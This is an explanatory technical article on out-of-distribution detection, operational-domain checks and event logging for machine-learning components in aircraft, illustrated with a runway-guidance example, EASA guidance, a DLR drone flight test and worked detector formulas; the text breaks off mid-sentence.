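# Out-of-distribution detection and logging for machine learning in aircraft, and how the logs are reviewed

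## Why an aircraft's model needs a check on its inputs

Out-of-distribution detection checks, while a machine-learning model is running, whether its latest input resembles the data engineers used to train and test it. This matters in aviation because those data are also the evidence for the model's safety. Engineers measure how often the model answers correctly on a large set of examples. The result applies to similar inputs, but the model's accuracy on other inputs is unknown. A monitor on the aircraft therefore compares each new input with the training data, or a summary of them, and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. The aircraft records each alarm, and people on the ground review the records to decide whether the model needs further training and a new approval.

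A visual landing guidance system helps a crew line up with a runway. A camera in the nose films the ground ahead, a model marks the four corners of the runway in each frame, and conventional software uses the corners to show whether the aircraft is left or right of the centreline and above or below the glide path. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, includes one such system, from a project with the developer Daedalean, among the use cases in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, also lists visual landing among the concrete uses of AI in aviation.

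Suppose an airport is repairing the first 300 metres of a runway. Painters have moved the threshold, the line where the usable landing surface begins, and added white arrows leading up to it. An aircraft arrives near sunset, when a hangar casts a sharp shadow across the old threshold. No training image shows arrows or a shadow like these. The model still returns four corners, because a model of this simple design does so for any image. The corners may be on the new threshold, on the old one or along the edge of the shadow. If they are on the old one, the guidance leads the aircraft down a path parallel to the correct one but, at the usual 3-degree angle, about 16 metres too low.

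### Training data, distribution and the frozen model

Programmers of conventional avionics work from written requirements, and a reviewer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Machine learning weakens that link. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes this as a new design paradigm in which statistical algorithms infer the intended behaviour from data, instead of engineers specifying and programming it.

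The runway model would be trained by supervised learning, the method that EASA treats most fully in Issue 02. People label the data by marking the true corners in each photograph. An algorithm runs the photographs through the model, and a cost function measures the gap between the model's corners and the labelled ones. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to shrink the gap. After many rounds, the parameters reflect whatever regularities in the photographs helped to shrink it. None of the parameters corresponds to "moved threshold", so nobody can look up how the model will handle a runway whose threshold has been moved.

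The distribution of the data is the pattern of what they contain: which conditions occur, in which combinations, and how often. Two sets of photographs can span the same range of sun angles and still differ in distribution, if one holds mostly noon pictures and the other mostly evening ones. A model's measured error rate depends on this pattern because it is an average. If a share *p* of the frames shows some difficult condition, then

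overall error rate = (1 − *p*) × (error rate on ordinary frames) + *p* × (error rate on difficult frames).

In a made-up example, a model errs on 1% of ordinary frames and 50% of frames that show a wet runway in low sun. If such frames make up 0.1% of the test set, the overall error rate is about 1.05%, so the weakness is hard to see. If the airline then opens routes on which 10% of frames look like this, the error rate rises to 5.9%, even though the model hasn't changed. A lasting change like this in the inputs is called a distribution shift. If the test set contains no such frames, the test result doesn't show how the model would handle them.

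The model does not adapt by itself in service. EASA limits its guidance to models that learn offline and are "frozen" at the time of approval, so the designer can change the parameters only through an approved update. This makes the assessor's job much easier, because the model in the aircraft remains the one that was tested. But it also means that the model handles the hundredth approach to the repaired runway no better than the first, and that every aircraft in the fleet has the same weakness. A person has to notice the pattern, and needs records to do so.

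### The declared conditions

Approval depends on a declaration of the conditions in which the system may work, which EASA asks for at two levels. The operational domain (OD) describes the environment in which the whole AI-based system should operate, including geography and weather. The operational design domain (ODD) refines those conditions for the AI/ML constituent, the part of the system that contains the trained model and the conventional software directly around it. In the runway system, the constituent would include the software that crops and rescales each frame, the model, and the software that checks and smooths the corners, but not the camera or the cockpit display.

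EASA uses the finer level because a system-level description lacks the detail that model design requires. "Daylight, visibility above 5 kilometres" may be enough for a pilot, but the developers of the runway model also need the sun's height and its bearing from the camera, the runway's width in pixels, the wetness of the surface, and some indication of how often each value occurs. They collect training data to cover the ODD, and the same ODD is the standard for monitoring inputs in service.

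A list of separate ranges is not always enough. EASA wants the OD to account for dependencies between parameters, because the acceptable range of one may depend on the value of another. How to document this remains fairly open. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a framework for defining both domains because, it says, developers have no further guidance on them.

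### Three questions about one frame

Engineers sometimes speak of a "bad input" as if that were a single property. The phrase covers three questions, and each calls for a different comparison:

- Is the input outside the declared domain? To find out, compare the measured conditions with the ODD.
- Is the input unlike the data on which engineers trained and tested the model? If so, it is an out-of-distribution input. The comparison is with a collection of examples.
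- Will the model get it wrong? An input that the model cannot handle correctly is an out-of-model-scope input, whether or not it looks unusual. Here the comparison is with the truth.

A frame can be inside the ODD but unlike the training data, and the model can still get it right. Suppose an ODD admits daylight approaches to wet or dry runways with the sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon. The developers gathered many pictures of wet runways under cloud and many of dry runways in low sun, but none of a wet runway in low sun. After a shower, an aircraft approaches a wet runway with the sun 8 degrees up and glare coming off the surface. The frame is inside the ODD because both values are within their ranges, but the training data lack this combination. The model still marks the runway's corners to within two pixels, because the grass beside the runway stands out against the glare. A check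 of the declared ranges gives no alarm for this frame, while a good monitor gives one even though the model is correct.

A more worrying frame might come from the same airport at noon, under ordinary cloud. The model marks the corners of a taxiway that runs parallel to the runway and is about as wide. The range check and the monitor may not flag this error, because the conditions lie within the domain and the picture resembles thousands in the training set. Catching it requires an independent source, such as the aircraft's satellite position compared with the surveyed coordinates of the runway.

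Monitors check how closely an input resembles familiar ones because the correct answer, which would reveal the model's error directly, is seldom available during the approach. An aircraft with another trustworthy fix on the runway would have less need of the model. Resemblance is a reasonable substitute, since testing supports the model's accuracy only on familiar inputs. But a resemblance test flags some frames that the model handles well and passes some that it handles badly, so it is not enough to support an applicant's claim that a monitor "detects model failures". The assessor should ask whether the evidence concerns the declared domain, the training data or the model's errors.

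### Who needs the records

No single organisation holds all the information needed for the answers. The design approval holder, which holds the approval of the aircraft or equipment design and is responsible for its continuing safety, has the training data or can demand them from its supplier. It is therefore the party that can determine whether a frame is unlike those data and have the model retrained. For each event, it needs the frame as the model received it, the corners that the model returned, and the version of the software that was running.

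The operator, usually an airline, can find out the circumstances of the event, such as that the airport had moved the runway threshold, that it had rained ten minutes earlier, or that the crew ignored the guidance and landed by eye. It wants answers from the records that it can act on soon. For example, it needs to know whether crews should stop using the function at one airport until the repairs are over, and whether the problem occurs on one aircraft, which would suggest a dirty lens, or at one runway.

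The authority, which grants the approval and oversees the other parties, needs evidence that the assumptions behind the approval still hold, and enough access to test that evidence independently. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation directors, EASA (2026) suggested questions for authorities to raise early, including how the applicant will detect and manage performance degradation and data drift after deployment, and what documentation, test evidence and audit access the authority needs for proportionate oversight. A yearly summary from the design approval holder would not be enough if the authority could not examine the events it summarizes.

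Safety investigators also need the records after an accident. In Issue 02, EASA gives data recording two purposes, continuous safety monitoring and support for incident and accident investigations, and sets specific objectives for the monitoring. Monitoring can work with a modest amount of data from every flight, while an investigator wants everything about one flight, including the minutes when no alarm sounded.

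### Which documents are binding

The EU's Basic Regulation, (EU) 2018/1139, and the regulations on airworthiness, air operations and occurrence reporting already bind these parties, whether or not an aircraft carries a trained model. As of autumn 2026, however, all the EASA texts written specifically for machine learning are guidance or drafts.

EASA published Issue 02 of the Concept Paper in March 2024 (EASA, 2024). In the foreword, EASA cautions that the paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. For now, the agency will accept machine learning only below the highest levels of criticality. EASA can still apply the paper to a particular project through a certification review item, a document that settles how an applicant must treat a point in its certification.

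In Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, EASA proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA publishes such notices to get comments on draft material before it issues its Opinions and Decisions, according to its *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*. EASA's consultation list shows that the consultation ran from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that the proposal was still awaiting responses to the comments.

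That proposal is general. A second is meant to adapt it to individual domains such as airworthiness and air operations, and Unmanned Airspace reported that it would follow in 2026. It has not appeared. The latest additions to EASA's public consultation list, where opening dates run to 1 December 2026, do not include it. EASA consults on some drafts outside that list, but its *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742*, which govern both proposals, provide for public consultation. Europe therefore has no published rule on machine learning specific to air operations, even in draft.

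The proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper is dated 3 June 2026, and EASA took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, to symbolic AI, and to advanced automation with the human user remote or absent. Issue 02 already covers a frozen model that learned from labelled images and assists a pilot.

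The AI Act is law, but its dates are a poor guide for an aircraft designer. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems under the Act's Annex I have been postponed to 2 August 2028. The Act affects aviation through Article 108, which amends the Basic Regulation, so EASA's timetable is the one to watch. EASA bases the rulemaking on Issue 02, so a team that plans its monitoring around that paper now is unlikely to waste the effort, though the details are likely to change.

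### An invented fleet

Alarm rates and review intervals mean little without a count of flights. An invented fleet of 40 aircraft, all with the camera-based runway system and each making 5 approaches a day, would make 200 approaches a day and 73,000 a year. The model processes 600 camera frames per approach, which is about two minutes at five frames a second. The fleet would therefore produce 120,000 frames a day and 43.8 million a year, far more than people could look through.

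This example also assumes that 1 approach in 1,000 has a confirmed out-of-distribution event, meaning that a reviewer has examined the record and agreed that the input was unlike the training data. The rate is per approach rather than per frame because a single occurrence, such as a strange marking, can stay in view for hundreds of consecutive frames. The rate is an assumption for the arithmetic and isn't based on any airline's service records. A real fleet's rate could be ten times higher or lower.

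If approaches were independent of one another, the chance of no event in *n* approaches would be 0.999 to the power *n*. For the invented fleet this gives:

| Records examined | Approaches | Expected events | Chance of no event |
|---|---|---|---|
| One aircraft, 30 days | 150 | 0.15 | 86% |
| Whole fleet, one day | 200 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Whole fleet, one week | 1,400 | 1.4 | 25% |
| Whole fleet, 30 days | 6,000 | 6 | 0.2% |
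| Whole fleet, one year | 73,000 | 73 | practically nil |

Someone following a single aircraft would wait 200 days, on average, for one event, and would have little chance of recognising a pattern. The pooled records of all 40 aircraft yield an event about every five days. The table assumes that events are independent, but a moved threshold affects every approach to that runway until the repairs are finished. Real events would therefore tend to cluster, with longer gaps between clusters than the table suggests.

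## Turning the declared operating conditions into checks

Software can test an operating condition only if the condition has a numerical range or a fixed list of values and something on the aircraft supplies the current value. It cannot test "a normal approach in good daylight" because that phrase gives neither a range nor a list. In Objective DA-03 of its concept paper, Issue 02, EASA asks the applicant to define the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD) and trace them to the matching parameters of the operational domain (OD), where these exist. Each parameter also needs a distribution, because the measured error rate depends on it.

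### A small domain for the runway model

The ODD below is for the invented fleet, and a real one would be longer. For example, EASA lists altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day, weather, and the brightness and contrast of the camera image for the visual landing system in Issue 02.

| Parameter | Operational requirement (OD) | Range in the ODD | Expected distribution | Source in flight |
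|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to aiming point | R1: guidance from 8 km to 300 m | 0.3 to 8 km | Even across the range | Satellite position, runway database |
| Glide angle | R2: approaches at 2.7 to 3.3 degrees | 2.5 to 3.5 degrees | 90% of frames between 2.8 and 3.2 | Height and distance |
| Visibility | R3: at least 5 km | At least 5 km | 10% of approaches below 8 km | Airport weather report |
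| Sun elevation | R4: daylight | At least 5 degrees | 15% of approaches below 15 degrees | Clock and position |
| Runway type | R5: paved runways | Asphalt or concrete | 70% asphalt, 30% concrete | Runway database |

The aiming point is where the glide path meets the runway. Every row traces to a requirement, but its range need not match the requirement's. The sun range is narrower than "daylight" because the developers have too few pictures from just after sunrise. The glide range is wider than the requirement, which EASA allows in exceptional cases to improve the model's performance. Image brightness, contrast and blur would not trace to any operational requirement, so EASA would treat them as derived requirements and want the applicant to pass them to the safety assessment.

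The ranges alone would admit some approaches that the model cannot handle, so this ODD also excludes two combinations. The distance may not exceed the visibility, and the sun may not be both below 15 degrees and within 30 degrees of the camera's bearing, where it would shine into the lens. With *d* for distance, *g* for glide angle, *v* for visibility, *s* for sun elevation and *b* for the angle between the camera's bearing and the sun's, the complete test is:

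inside the ODD = (0.3 ≤ *d* ≤ 8) and (2.5 ≤ *g* ≤ 3.5) and (*v* ≥ 5) and (*s* ≥ 5) and (runway is paved) and (*d* ≤ *v*) and not (*s* < 15 and *b* < 30).

For example, an aircraft 6 km from the aiming point and 314 metres above it has a glide angle of arctan(314/6,000), or 3.0 degrees. The runway is asphalt, the sun is 20 degrees above the horizon and the visibility is 5.5 km. Each value is within its range, but the frame is outside the ODD because the runway is farther away than the visibility. About eight seconds later, the aircraft passes the 5.5 km point and the approach is inside the ODD.

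Checking whether the distribution still holds requires data from many approaches rather than a single frame. The invented fleet makes 6,000 approaches in 30 days, and the ODD predicts that 900 of them will have the sun below 15 degrees. If approaches were independent, the standard deviation would be about 28, but real approaches are not fully independent, so this is only a rough guide. Even so, a count of 1,500 would be strong evidence of a distribution shift, perhaps because of a winter timetable, although all 1,500 approaches might pass the test above.

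The sources of the values need as much scrutiny as the limits. The aircraft can calculate the sun's position to a fraction of a degree, but a weather report may be half an hour old and describes the airport as a whole. The specification also has to state what happens when a value is missing, and the cautious choice is to treat the frame as outside the ODD. EASA wants experts in both the aircraft system and the machine-learning part to review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies.

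### Kinds of data inside and outside the domain

A boundary only separates inputs into inside and outside, but developers need finer distinctions to decide what to train on, test and monitor. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Fateh Kaakai of Thales and three co-authors, provides terms for these distinctions. The paper grew out of work on an industry standard, and EASA uses most of the same terms in its guidance on DA-03.

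- Nominal data lie in the interior of the ODD's distribution and are correct.
- An edge case lies on the boundary, with exactly one parameter at its highest or lowest valid value.
- A corner case combines extreme values. It is feasible if the combination is part of what the function should handle, and infeasible if it is not.
- An outlier lies outside the ODD. Infeasible corner cases are outliers.
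- An inlier is a wrong value that falls inside the ODD after an error in handling the data, such as a confusion of units.
- A novelty lies inside the ODD as written, but would lie outside if the ODD had included a parameter that its designers left out.

The formal definition of a corner case requires "at least one" parameter at an extreme, so every edge case would also be a corner case. The paper's corner cases have two extreme values, so a team would do better to write "two or more" in its documents.

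The paper's example is a flight envelope, the set of altitudes and speeds at which an aircraft may fly. It gives speed as a Mach number, a fraction of the speed of sound. A machine-learning constituent works during take-off, at Mach 0 to 0.4 and at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The designers have too few take-off data from below sea level, so they restrict the model itself to altitudes of zero and above. The same point can then belong to one category for the model and another for the constituent around it:

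| Mach number and altitude | Category for the model | Category for the constituent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal |
| 0.4 at 0 ft | Corner case | Edge case |
| 0.4 at −1,300 ft | Outlier | Feasible corner case |
| 0 at 15,000 ft, where no airport has a runway | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case |
| 0.35 at 2,000 ft, after a scaling error turned 20,000 into 2,000 | Inlier | Inlier |
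| 0.3 at 14,000 ft, in air warmer than the training data assumed | Novelty | Novelty |

An outlier can also reveal a mistake in the ODD. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the designers meant to include these aircraft, the readings between Mach 0.4 and 0.5 are legitimate operations missing from the ODD, and the designers should extend both the ODD and the training data. Kaakai and colleagues therefore want the analysis of outliers from service to feed back into both domains.

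Inliers and novelties are harder to catch because they pass a correct range check. On the runway system, an inlier would arise if software read a visibility of 6,000 feet as 6,000 metres. The value would pass the check, although the true visibility of 1.8 km would be far below the limit. The paper suggests comparing independent sources to find such errors. The repaired runway is a novelty because distance, glide angle, visibility, sun and surface are all in range, but the ODD has no parameter for temporary markings such as the white arrows.

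Kaakai and colleagues warn that operational monitoring may not detect novelties at all. They reason that if a monitor could recognise them, the designers would already have made the relevant feature a parameter of the ODD. This argument is convincing for a monitor that tests declared parameters, but less convincing for one that compares the frame with the training images, which could react to the arrows even though nobody had listed them.

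### What EASA asks a system to monitor

EASA's objectives come with "anticipated means of compliance", which are suggestions for meeting them. One of these, MOC SA-01-3, covers exposure to data outside the OD or ODD. When an input leaves the ODD, EASA expects monitoring to detect this and expects other functions in the constituent to keep delivering the intended behaviour. In the runway system, conventional software could carry the last good position forward for a second or two while a reflection passes. When an input leaves the OD, the intended function can no longer be fulfilled, so monitoring, alerts and procedures have to keep the operation safe, for instance by removing the guidance from the display and having the crew continue by eye or go around.

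Three further objectives describe what the applicant's system should be able to monitor. EXP-05 covers whether inputs are within the ODD, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". EXP-06 covers whether outputs are within the specified performance boundaries, and EXP-07 covers whether they meet a specified level of confidence. EXP-04 requires the system to produce the confidence value used in this last check, and EXP-08 includes the results of all three checks in the data to record.

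The output check is the hardest to define because the system has no true corners to compare with. The runway system could instead check that the four corners form the outline of a runway seen in perspective, and that the calculated position does not jump 50 metres between frames a fifth of a second apart. For its landing use case, EASA suggests comparing outputs with satellite positioning and the radio-based instrument landing system, when these are available.

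An applicant needs all three checks because each misses some problems. An image of the parallel taxiway at noon passes the input check and perhaps the confidence check, and only the comparison with the satellite fix reveals the error. A smear on the lens can lower the model's confidence while all five parameters of the small ODD stay in range. When the sun is too low, the model may return plausible corners with high confidence, and only the input check detects that the light is outside the tested conditions.

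In Objective DA-02, EASA tells applicants which requirements to capture, and it lists ODD monitoring and the detection of out-of-distribution inputs as separate items. Checks on declared ranges therefore cover only part of what EASA expects.

These objectives come from guidance written specifically for machine learning. In NPA 2025-07, EASA starts instead from the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Section 2). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as technology-independent. To apply such a requirement to a camera frame, an applicant would still have to define something like the checks in EXP-05 to EXP-07. The proposed Issue 03 may change the wording or numbering of the objectives, so compliance documents should give the issue number with each objective they cite.

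### A flight test of a domain monitor

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has flown a monitor of this kind. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, studied an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing pad. An onboard model looks for people in images from a downward-facing camera. For the October 2022 test, the team used a six-rotor drone in place of the taxi and mannequins in place of people.

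The OD allowed altitudes up to 100 metres, speeds up to 15 metres per second and camera angles up to 45 degrees either way, in daylight and good weather over one airfield. The ODD was narrower, with altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of at most 10 metres per second and camera angles of at most 10 degrees. The team chose these limits from the available training data and engineering judgement. Altitude determines how many pixels a person fills, speed can blur the picture, and camera angle changes a person's apparent shape.

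A separate sub-monitor checked each condition. The altitude monitor needed height above the ground, which the satellite receiver does not give, so software subtracted the terrain height on a stored map from the measured altitude. The speed and camera-angle monitors used the drone's velocity and attitude. A fourth monitor compared the drone's position with four overlapping geofences, or virtual boundaries on a map. The geofences kept the drone over the plain background of the airfield, away from the trees, streets and houses that would make detection harder. Another component measured properties of the image. A "safety switch" combined the results and marked a detection as trustworthy only if no monitor detected a problem.

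The team flew the same waypoints twelve times and changed the conditions:

| Flight | Altitude | Speed | Camera | Relation to the ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | Inside |
| 3 | 20 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | On the lower altitude limit |
| 4 | 20 m | 15 m/s | Vertical | Too fast |
| 5 | 80 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | Too high |
| 6 | 10 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | Too low |
| 9, 10 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Tilted 45 degrees | Too much tilt |
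| 11 | 15 m | 15 m/s | Vertical | Too low and too fast |
| 12 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Vertical, tape over the lens | Inside, but blurred |

The camera recorded 6,993 images. The team picked 587 at random and labelled the 684 mannequins in them by hand. Over all 587 images, precision (the share of detections that were correct) was 0.74, and recall (the share of mannequins that the model detected) was 0.51. When the team kept only the images within the ODD, precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.87.

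This is good evidence that the model works better inside its domain than well outside it, but weaker evidence that the limits are in the right place. The high flight was at 80 metres and the tilted ones at 45 degrees, so the test doesn't show where performance starts to fall. To find that point for altitude, a team would need labelled images from 45, 50, 55 and 60 metres. Torens and colleagues also don't say how many of the 587 images were inside the ODD, so readers can't judge how precise the two higher figures are. The model still missed 13% of the mannequins (a recall of 0.87) in conditions that the domain monitor accepted.

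The monitor drew its results on the video for an operator on the ground and did not control the drone. The team lists connecting it to the autopilot as future work.

In Flight 12, three layers of transparent tape blurred the lens while every flight parameter stayed within its limits, so checks on altitude, speed and tilt could not reveal the fault. The image component calculated brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and the share of pixels that lie on edges. The first three were similar with and without tape. The share of edge pixels was at most 0.01 with tape and at least 0.1 without it, so any threshold between those values would have separated the taped images from the untaped ones. The test covered only one strong, artificial blur over one airfield, and a light film of dirt might be harder to detect.

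### From a domain model to monitor code

In the flight test, the altitude, speed and angle monitors ran in RTLola, a formal language for stating conditions on streams of data. In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues generate the code from the ODD. If engineers write the conditions by hand instead, the code may come to differ from the approved ODD.

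An engineer first builds a domain model in a graphical tool. The model is a tree whose main branches cover the environment, fixed objects and moving objects. One of its leaves is the drone's state, where the engineer enters limits such as an altitude of 20 to 50 metres, with warnings at 25 and 45. The tool exports the tree as a YAML text file. A Python program reads the file and writes an RTLola "input" for each value and a "trigger" for each limit. The triggers can then run over a recorded log, or on the aircraft once a compiler has turned them into C++ or Rust.

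In RTLola, the sun limits of the invented runway ODD would look roughly like this:

```
input sun_elevation: Float64
input sun_offset: Float64
trigger sun_elevation < 5.0 "sun too low"
trigger sun_elevation < 15.0 && sun_offset < 30.0 "glare"
```

The first trigger tests a single limit, the kind of trigger DLR's program generates. The second tests an excluded combination, which an engineer might have to add by hand.

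A person still has to match each ODD parameter to a log column by hand, because the drone's autopilot writes dozens of log files with their own column names. Units and reference points can also differ. Altitude is in metres above the ground in the ODD but in millimetres above sea level in the log. In DLR's example, the limits of 20 and 50 metres become 200 and 230, which implies ground at 180 metres. If someone corrected the offset but forgot the unit, a drone 30 metres above the ground would appear in the log as 210,000, and the upper trigger would fire on every line. Torens and colleagues also suggest taking the first altitude in the log as zero, which is simpler but reliable only if the log starts on the ground and the terrain is flat.

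The generated monitors were tried on logs from the drone flights, where one trigger reported an altitude violation, and on logs from a flight simulator. In the simulator, a Boeing 737 started within an ODD of 10,000 to 15,000 feet, and a script then changed the autopilot's targets to make it leave that range. These trials check the translation from the model to the code, but they can't show that the limits in the model are right.

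The method also depends on sensors. An engineer can enter "cloudy" or "urban" in the tree, but the aircraft may have no instrument that measures it. Rules can define some high-level terms using simpler ones, such as light rain by droplet size and rain rate. Others need outside data. If nothing can supply a parameter, or its sensor fails, the system cannot establish that it is inside the ODD. Torens and colleagues conclude that the machine-learning component cannot be used safely in that case.

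### Why range checks fail for images

EASA expects boundaries to be relatively simple to monitor for a few sensor values. Five parameters divided into ten intervals each give 100,000 combinations, and engineers can describe the acceptable ones with a handful of rules. Experts can review the meaning of each parameter, and a test flight can approach its limit.

The input image to EASA's landing system has 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 786,432 numbers between 0 and 255. A range check on these numbers would pass every picture the camera can produce, including pure noise. Narrowing each range to the values found in training would hardly help, because the same pixel shows sky, grass, shadow and white paint over thousands of approaches. A runway is recognisable from the relations between pixels, and nobody can write down which of those relations are acceptable.

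Reducing the image to a few properties makes range checks possible again, as the taped lens showed, but it discards most of the information in the picture. Randomly shuffling all the pixels of a runway photograph would not change its brightness, saturation or entropy, as DLR calculates them. Shuffling would change the share of edge pixels, but a few white arrows in front of a moved threshold would barely affect that share. To detect the arrows, a monitor has to compare the frame with what the model learned from its training images, as statistical detectors do.

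## How detectors score an unfamiliar input

A statistical detector turns each camera frame into a single number, the score, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Detectors differ mainly in whether they compute the score from the image itself, the numbers inside the model or the model's answer. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) review all three kinds in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They note that most of these methods were meant for image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, and that very few exist for models that locate an object in the picture.

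A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that enters the last layer contains the features, the model's summary of the image. An image of 786,432 numbers might shrink to 384 features. The last layer of a classifier turns the features into one raw value per class, called a logit, while the last layer of the runway model turns them into corner positions.

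The resource estimates below assume 384 features, 100,000 training images and four bytes per number. They are calculated for the invented fleet and have not been measured on avionics hardware. In every formula, a higher score means a less familiar input.

### Maximum softmax probability and energy

Suppose the runway system also has a small classifier that labels part of the image as runway, taxiway or road. The softmax function converts its three logits *v* into probabilities that add up to 1:

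*p*ᵢ = exp(*v*ᵢ) / [exp(*v*₁) + exp(*v*₂) + exp(*v*₃)]

The simplest detector treats a low top probability as a sign of an unfamiliar image, so its score is 1 − max *p*ᵢ. The energy score uses the same logits without the division:

energy = −log [exp(*v*₁) + exp(*v*₂) + exp(*v*₃)]

Two made-up images show the difference:

| Logits for runway, taxiway, road | Top probability | Softmax score | Energy |
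|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 | 0.003 | −8.0 |
| 3, −3, −4 | 0.997 | 0.003 | −3.0 |

All three logits of the lower image are 5 smaller than those of the upper image. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the softmax score is the same for both images, while the energy is 5 higher for the lower one. When an input provides little evidence for any class, the network may produce low logits for all of them, and the division in softmax removes this information from the score.

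Both detectors store only a threshold and need a few exponentials per frame. The softmax score fails when the model is confidently wrong. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, warns against treating softmax probabilities as a measure of uncertainty before someone has checked their calibration. In a calibrated model, about 30% of the answers with a confidence of 70% are wrong. Modern networks are often poorly calibrated. After training, engineers can correct the probabilities with Platt scaling, a simple rescaling fitted to validation images. Those images come from the same distribution as the training set, so the correction gives no assurance about unfamiliar inputs, such as a runway whose landing threshold has been moved.

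The energy score can fail too, because an unfamiliar image may produce large logits. A road with bold white edge lines could give a higher "runway" logit than a real runway with faded paint.

### Mahalanobis distance

Features can reveal more than the final answer because they describe many aspects of the image. A Mahalanobis detector summarises the training features by their mean *μ* and their covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. The distance *D* of a new frame with features *z* is then

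*D*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. As a two-dimensional example, let sun elevation and average image brightness stand in for the features. In the invented training set, sun elevation has a mean of 40 degrees and a standard deviation of 20 degrees. Brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 10. The camera's exposure is fixed, so images get brighter as the sun rises, and the correlation between sun elevation and brightness is 0.9. The range checks accept a sun elevation of at least 5 degrees and a brightness from 90 to 150.

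A frame arrives with the sun at 20 degrees and a brightness of 130, because a wet runway is reflecting glare into the camera. It passes both range checks. The distance calculation takes four steps:

1. Subtract the means: (20 − 40, 130 − 120) = (−20, 10).
2. Write down the covariance matrix. The variances are 20² = 400 and 10² = 100, and the covariance is 0.9 × 20 × 10 = 180.
3. Invert the matrix. Its determinant is 400 × 100 − 180² = 7,600, so the inverse has 100/7,600 and 400/7,600 on the diagonal and −180/7,600 in the other two places.
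4. Combine the results: *D*² = [100 × (−20)² + 2 × (−180) × (−20) × 10 + 400 × 10²] / 7,600 = 152,000 / 7,600 = 20.

The distance is √20, or about 4.5. A frame with the sun at 60 degrees and the same brightness of 130 is also one standard deviation from each mean, but its *D*² is only 8,000/7,600 and its distance about 1.0, because bright pictures are ordinary under a high sun. With the sun at 20 degrees, training pictures have an average brightness of 111 and a standard deviation of about 4.4, so a brightness of 130 is more than four standard deviations above average. If the training data followed a normal distribution exactly, only about 1 frame in 22,000 would have a distance of √20 or more.

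Real training sets have gaps of this kind. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a landing system that Daedalean studied with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The data included few images in which the glide slope and the lateral deviation were both high, because such approaches can be dangerous to fly. When the researchers divided the position parameters into 1,000 combinations of intervals, only about 700 contained any data.

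With 384 features, the detector stores a mean and 73,920 distinct matrix entries, which take up about 0.3 megabytes. Scoring each frame takes roughly 150,000 multiplications, far fewer than running the network itself requires.

Scoring an input by its distance from the training mean assumes that the training data cluster around that mean. Suppose half the training images show dark asphalt with a brightness near 80 and half show pale concrete near 160. The mean is 120, so a frame with a brightness of 120 gets a distance of zero even though no training image has a brightness near 120. Developers who know about the two groups could solve this case by storing a separate mean for each surface and using the smaller distance.

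Two features that almost always change together also cause a problem. Their difference has a tiny variance, and dividing by that variance can turn a harmless rounding mismatch between the ground computer and the aircraft into a large distance.

A distance computed from a network's features can't recover information that the features have lost. If the network has learned to treat all white paint alike, the arrows before a displaced threshold may produce nearly the same features as ordinary markings. More generally, Cima and colleagues explain that if the reduced data have the wrong distribution, the original images do too, but the images can still be unfamiliar when the reduced data have the right distribution.

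### Nearest-neighbour distance

A nearest-neighbour detector keeps the training features themselves and needs no assumption about the shape of the cloud. It measures the straight-line distance from the new frame's features to every stored example and takes the *k*-th smallest:

score = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖

Here *z*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th closest stored example. Developers often rescale each list of features to length 1 first, so that the overall strength of the features doesn't dominate the result. In the asphalt and concrete example, this detector would give the frame with a brightness of 120 a high score, because even its closest neighbours in both groups are far away.

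Storing all 100,000 examples takes 154 megabytes, and comparing a frame with each of them takes about 38 million multiplications, about 260 times as many as the Mahalanobis distance. Keeping only every tenth example cuts both figures by a factor of ten but leaves rare conditions with even fewer neighbours. Those conditions can then cause false alarms, even though the developers included them on purpose.

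Video causes the opposite error, because one landing approach supplies hundreds of nearly identical examples. With *k* = 10, a single unusual approach in the training set is enough to make every later one like it look familiar, even if the model learned little from it. Counting at most one neighbour from each approach avoids this.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a separate network that learns to copy its input through a narrow middle layer. Its encoder compresses the image to a short code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training on the runway images adjusts both parts to keep the copying error small. On an unfamiliar image the error should be larger, because the code has no efficient way to describe what is new. The score is the average squared difference between the image *x* and its copy *x̂* over the *N* pixel values:

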